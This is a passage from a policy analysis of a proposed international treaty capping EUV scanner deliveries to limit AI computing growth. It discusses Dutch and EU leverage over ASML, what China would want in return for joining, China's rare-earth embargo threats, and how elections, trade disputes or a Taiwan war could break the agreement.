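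The forum post is therefore right about what Europe could physically do, and Dylan about which threats the Netherlands could credibly make. However, Dylan's post is a preview of a longer paper and does not say how many officials were interviewed, and former American officials may not want to admit that a small ally worried them. The Dutch also never threatened to stop EUV deliveries, so the interviews cannot show how Washington would have reacted to a threat. Dylan's view does fit the events of late 2026, when the MATCH Act went into the defence bill despite opposition from six European governments.

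The EU would be in a stronger position, because it includes Zeiss and Trumpf and has its own legal tools. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that European law offers several ways to soften the effects of foreign laws that reach into Europe, but declined to say which might apply. One option is the blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws. It had little effect when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, because large European firms left Iran rather than lose the American market. Another is the anti-coercion instrument of 2023, which allows the EU to answer economic pressure with tariffs and other restrictions.

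Europe could therefore probably not impose a treaty limit on the United States, but it could still refuse to deliver scanners to a country that broke a limit the United States supported. If the United States wanted to leave the treaty, the Netherlands could slow the growth of American AI computing only by accepting a punishment that no Dutch government has yet been willing to risk.

### From denying China to binding everyone

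The present controls do not require China's consent, and China has promised nothing under them. It can therefore build its own scanners, buy parts through intermediaries and stockpile DUV machines without breaking any commitment. A treaty would require China to declare the Shenzhen project, count any scanner it built and admit inspectors to SMIC. In return, the United States and its allies would have to accept limits on their own fabs, which they do not accept now.

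A modest cap on the other members would not give China enough in return. Under the sample treaty clause, their capacity at the end of 2030 would be only 22 percent below what ASML's plans imply, while China's starting share would be zero. If China stayed out, it could have 70 machines of its own by 2034 in the fast case. To join, its government would probably want either a much tighter cap on the others or a share of the scanners.

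If negotiators offered China a tenth of each year's allowance from 2028, it would receive 38 units over five years, or about 30 Low-NA machines at the speeds ASML plans. At Patel's rate, these could print chips for eight or nine gigawatts of data centres a year by the end of 2032. Chinese-made EUV scanners would not reach ten gigawatts until 2034 on the fast estimate, or 2043 on the slow one. From an American point of view, the treaty would give China most of what the controls have denied it, two to eleven years earlier than its own scanners would, and China would keep the machines if it withdrew.

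Finished chips would be safer to offer. TSMC could make a fixed quota for Chinese customers, and because chips soon become outdated, the other members could credibly threaten to stop deliveries if China broke the rules. However, China would still depend on Taiwan for its most advanced AI chips, a dependence its industrial policy is meant to end. It would also want assurance that a new American president could not cancel the quota.

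American politics is moving away from both offers. The same defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. In November the Commerce Department began blocking Chinese firms from using large clusters of such chips abroad. If the MATCH Act passes with its five-year term, the president could hardly offer China more DUV machines or easier servicing before the end of 2031 without a new act of Congress. Amuse on X opposes the bill, arguing that it takes choices away from Trump as a negotiator. The same argument applies to anyone negotiating a scanner treaty.

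The allies would have different things to lose:

- **The United States** would give up part of its lead in computing power, which its current policy aims to extend.
- **Taiwan and South Korea** would have to limit the growth of their largest companies. Many people in Taiwan also believe that the world's need for its chips helps to protect the island.
- **The Netherlands** would lose sales. The sample clause would cost ASML about $13 billion in 2029. China provides about a fifth of the company's revenue, or roughly 6.5 billion euros at the 2025 level. ASML might therefore lose more from a treaty than from a complete loss of the Chinese market.

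A universal rule would suit European law better than the present regime in one respect, because it would treat all countries alike. But a fixed yearly total would conflict with the Dutch practice of judging each application on its merits, because officials would have to refuse even harmless buyers once the total was reached. The Netherlands would need a new law to refuse them, since Article 9 allows controls only for public security or human rights, and a court might doubt that a scanner for a phone chip fab in Japan threatens either.

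### China's counter-leverage

China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within two months some car factories abroad stopped production for lack of magnets. In October it announced broader rules that would have covered foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with closer review of uses in advanced chipmaking. These rules closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule.

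In the truce that followed, Trump agreed to suspend for a year a new rule extending American controls to the affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China suspended its October rules for the same period. China had used rare earths to obtain a concession on technology controls, which the Dutch never managed to do with ASML. China met Dylan's third condition because it could withstand retaliation for long enough.

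A long rare-earth embargo could also delay ASML's production, because the stages that carry masks and wafers use powerful rare-earth magnets. But ASML needs only small quantities and could stockpile them. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers need far more, so they would feel an embargo first and press their governments to settle.

A rare earth embargo does damage within weeks or months, much sooner than a halt in scanner deliveries. China could therefore answer an accusation of cheating with an embargo that takes effect well before the other members' sanctions do. This advantage should shrink as other countries build refineries and magnet plants, but that takes years, and China would probably still have some of it halfway through a ten-year treaty.

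CSIS counts at least five laws since 2020 that gave China new ways to apply such economic pressure, including an equivalent of the American blacklist. Sjoerdsma's June answers describe a newer decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. China plans a list of foreign organisations that help carry out such laws. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML could face American penalties for servicing a Chinese fab and Chinese penalties for refusing.

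The Dutch have already faced this kind of pressure. In the autumn of 2025 their government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and carmakers on several continents warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A treaty that depended on the Netherlands to punish Chinese violations would need to promise the Dutch help against such retaliation, for example through shared stockpiles or a requirement that all members impose the same penalty on the same day.

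Mutual dependence could also help keep the agreement in force. If China relied on a quota of foreign chips and the others relied on Chinese rare earths, each side could quickly hurt the other by cutting off supplies, so neither would need to trust the other much. The 2025 truce worked this way, but it lasted only one year at a time. Chipmakers plan fabs several years ahead, so they could not base those plans on an agreement that might lapse every autumn.

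### What could break the agreement

An ordinary trade dispute is the most likely cause of a breakdown. Scanners, chips and rare earths are among these governments' strongest economic weapons, and they have used all three for purposes unrelated to AI safety. A government in a dispute over car tariffs could delay scanner licences, and the other side might then suspend inspections. Negotiators could reduce this risk by barring members from using treaty obligations to retaliate in other disputes, but no court could enforce such a clause against a great power.

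American elections threaten the agreement almost as much. A ten-year treaty signed in 2028 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, three years after agreeing to it. Senate approval would make withdrawal politically harder but would not prevent it. The Senate had approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the United States still withdrew in 2019. Congress could also break the agreement unintentionally by passing a law like the MATCH Act that took back what the president had promised China.

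China would have less reason to stay in a treaty once it could build its own EUV scanners. In the fast case, it would ship its first ten machines in 2032, the fifth year of a treaty signed in 2028. Until then, access to foreign chips or scanners would give China a strong reason to comply. Afterwards, it could leave and keep adding computing power, and the other members would want to raise their own cap. The parties could prepare for this by agreeing in advance how many Chinese machines the cap would allow.

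An unproven accusation could do as much harm as real cheating. The 2026 dispute over whether ASML equipment had reached China was between allies, and Šefčovič was still insisting in November that Europe's controls had no leaks. If the United States made a similar accusation against China under a treaty, domestic politics might force the US government to act before inspectors finished. A fixed investigation period, during which no member could suspend its obligations, would help if both sides respected it.

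War over Taiwan is less likely than any of these but would end the agreement. If Taiwan has about 42 percent of the world's EUV scanners, as its share of recent equipment sales outside China suggests, a blockade or invasion could leave more than 140 of the 340 machines unusable or inaccessible. The sample clause requires inspectors to confirm the losses, but they could not enter a war zone, and the United States, South Korea and Japan would start replacing the lost capacity without waiting for them.
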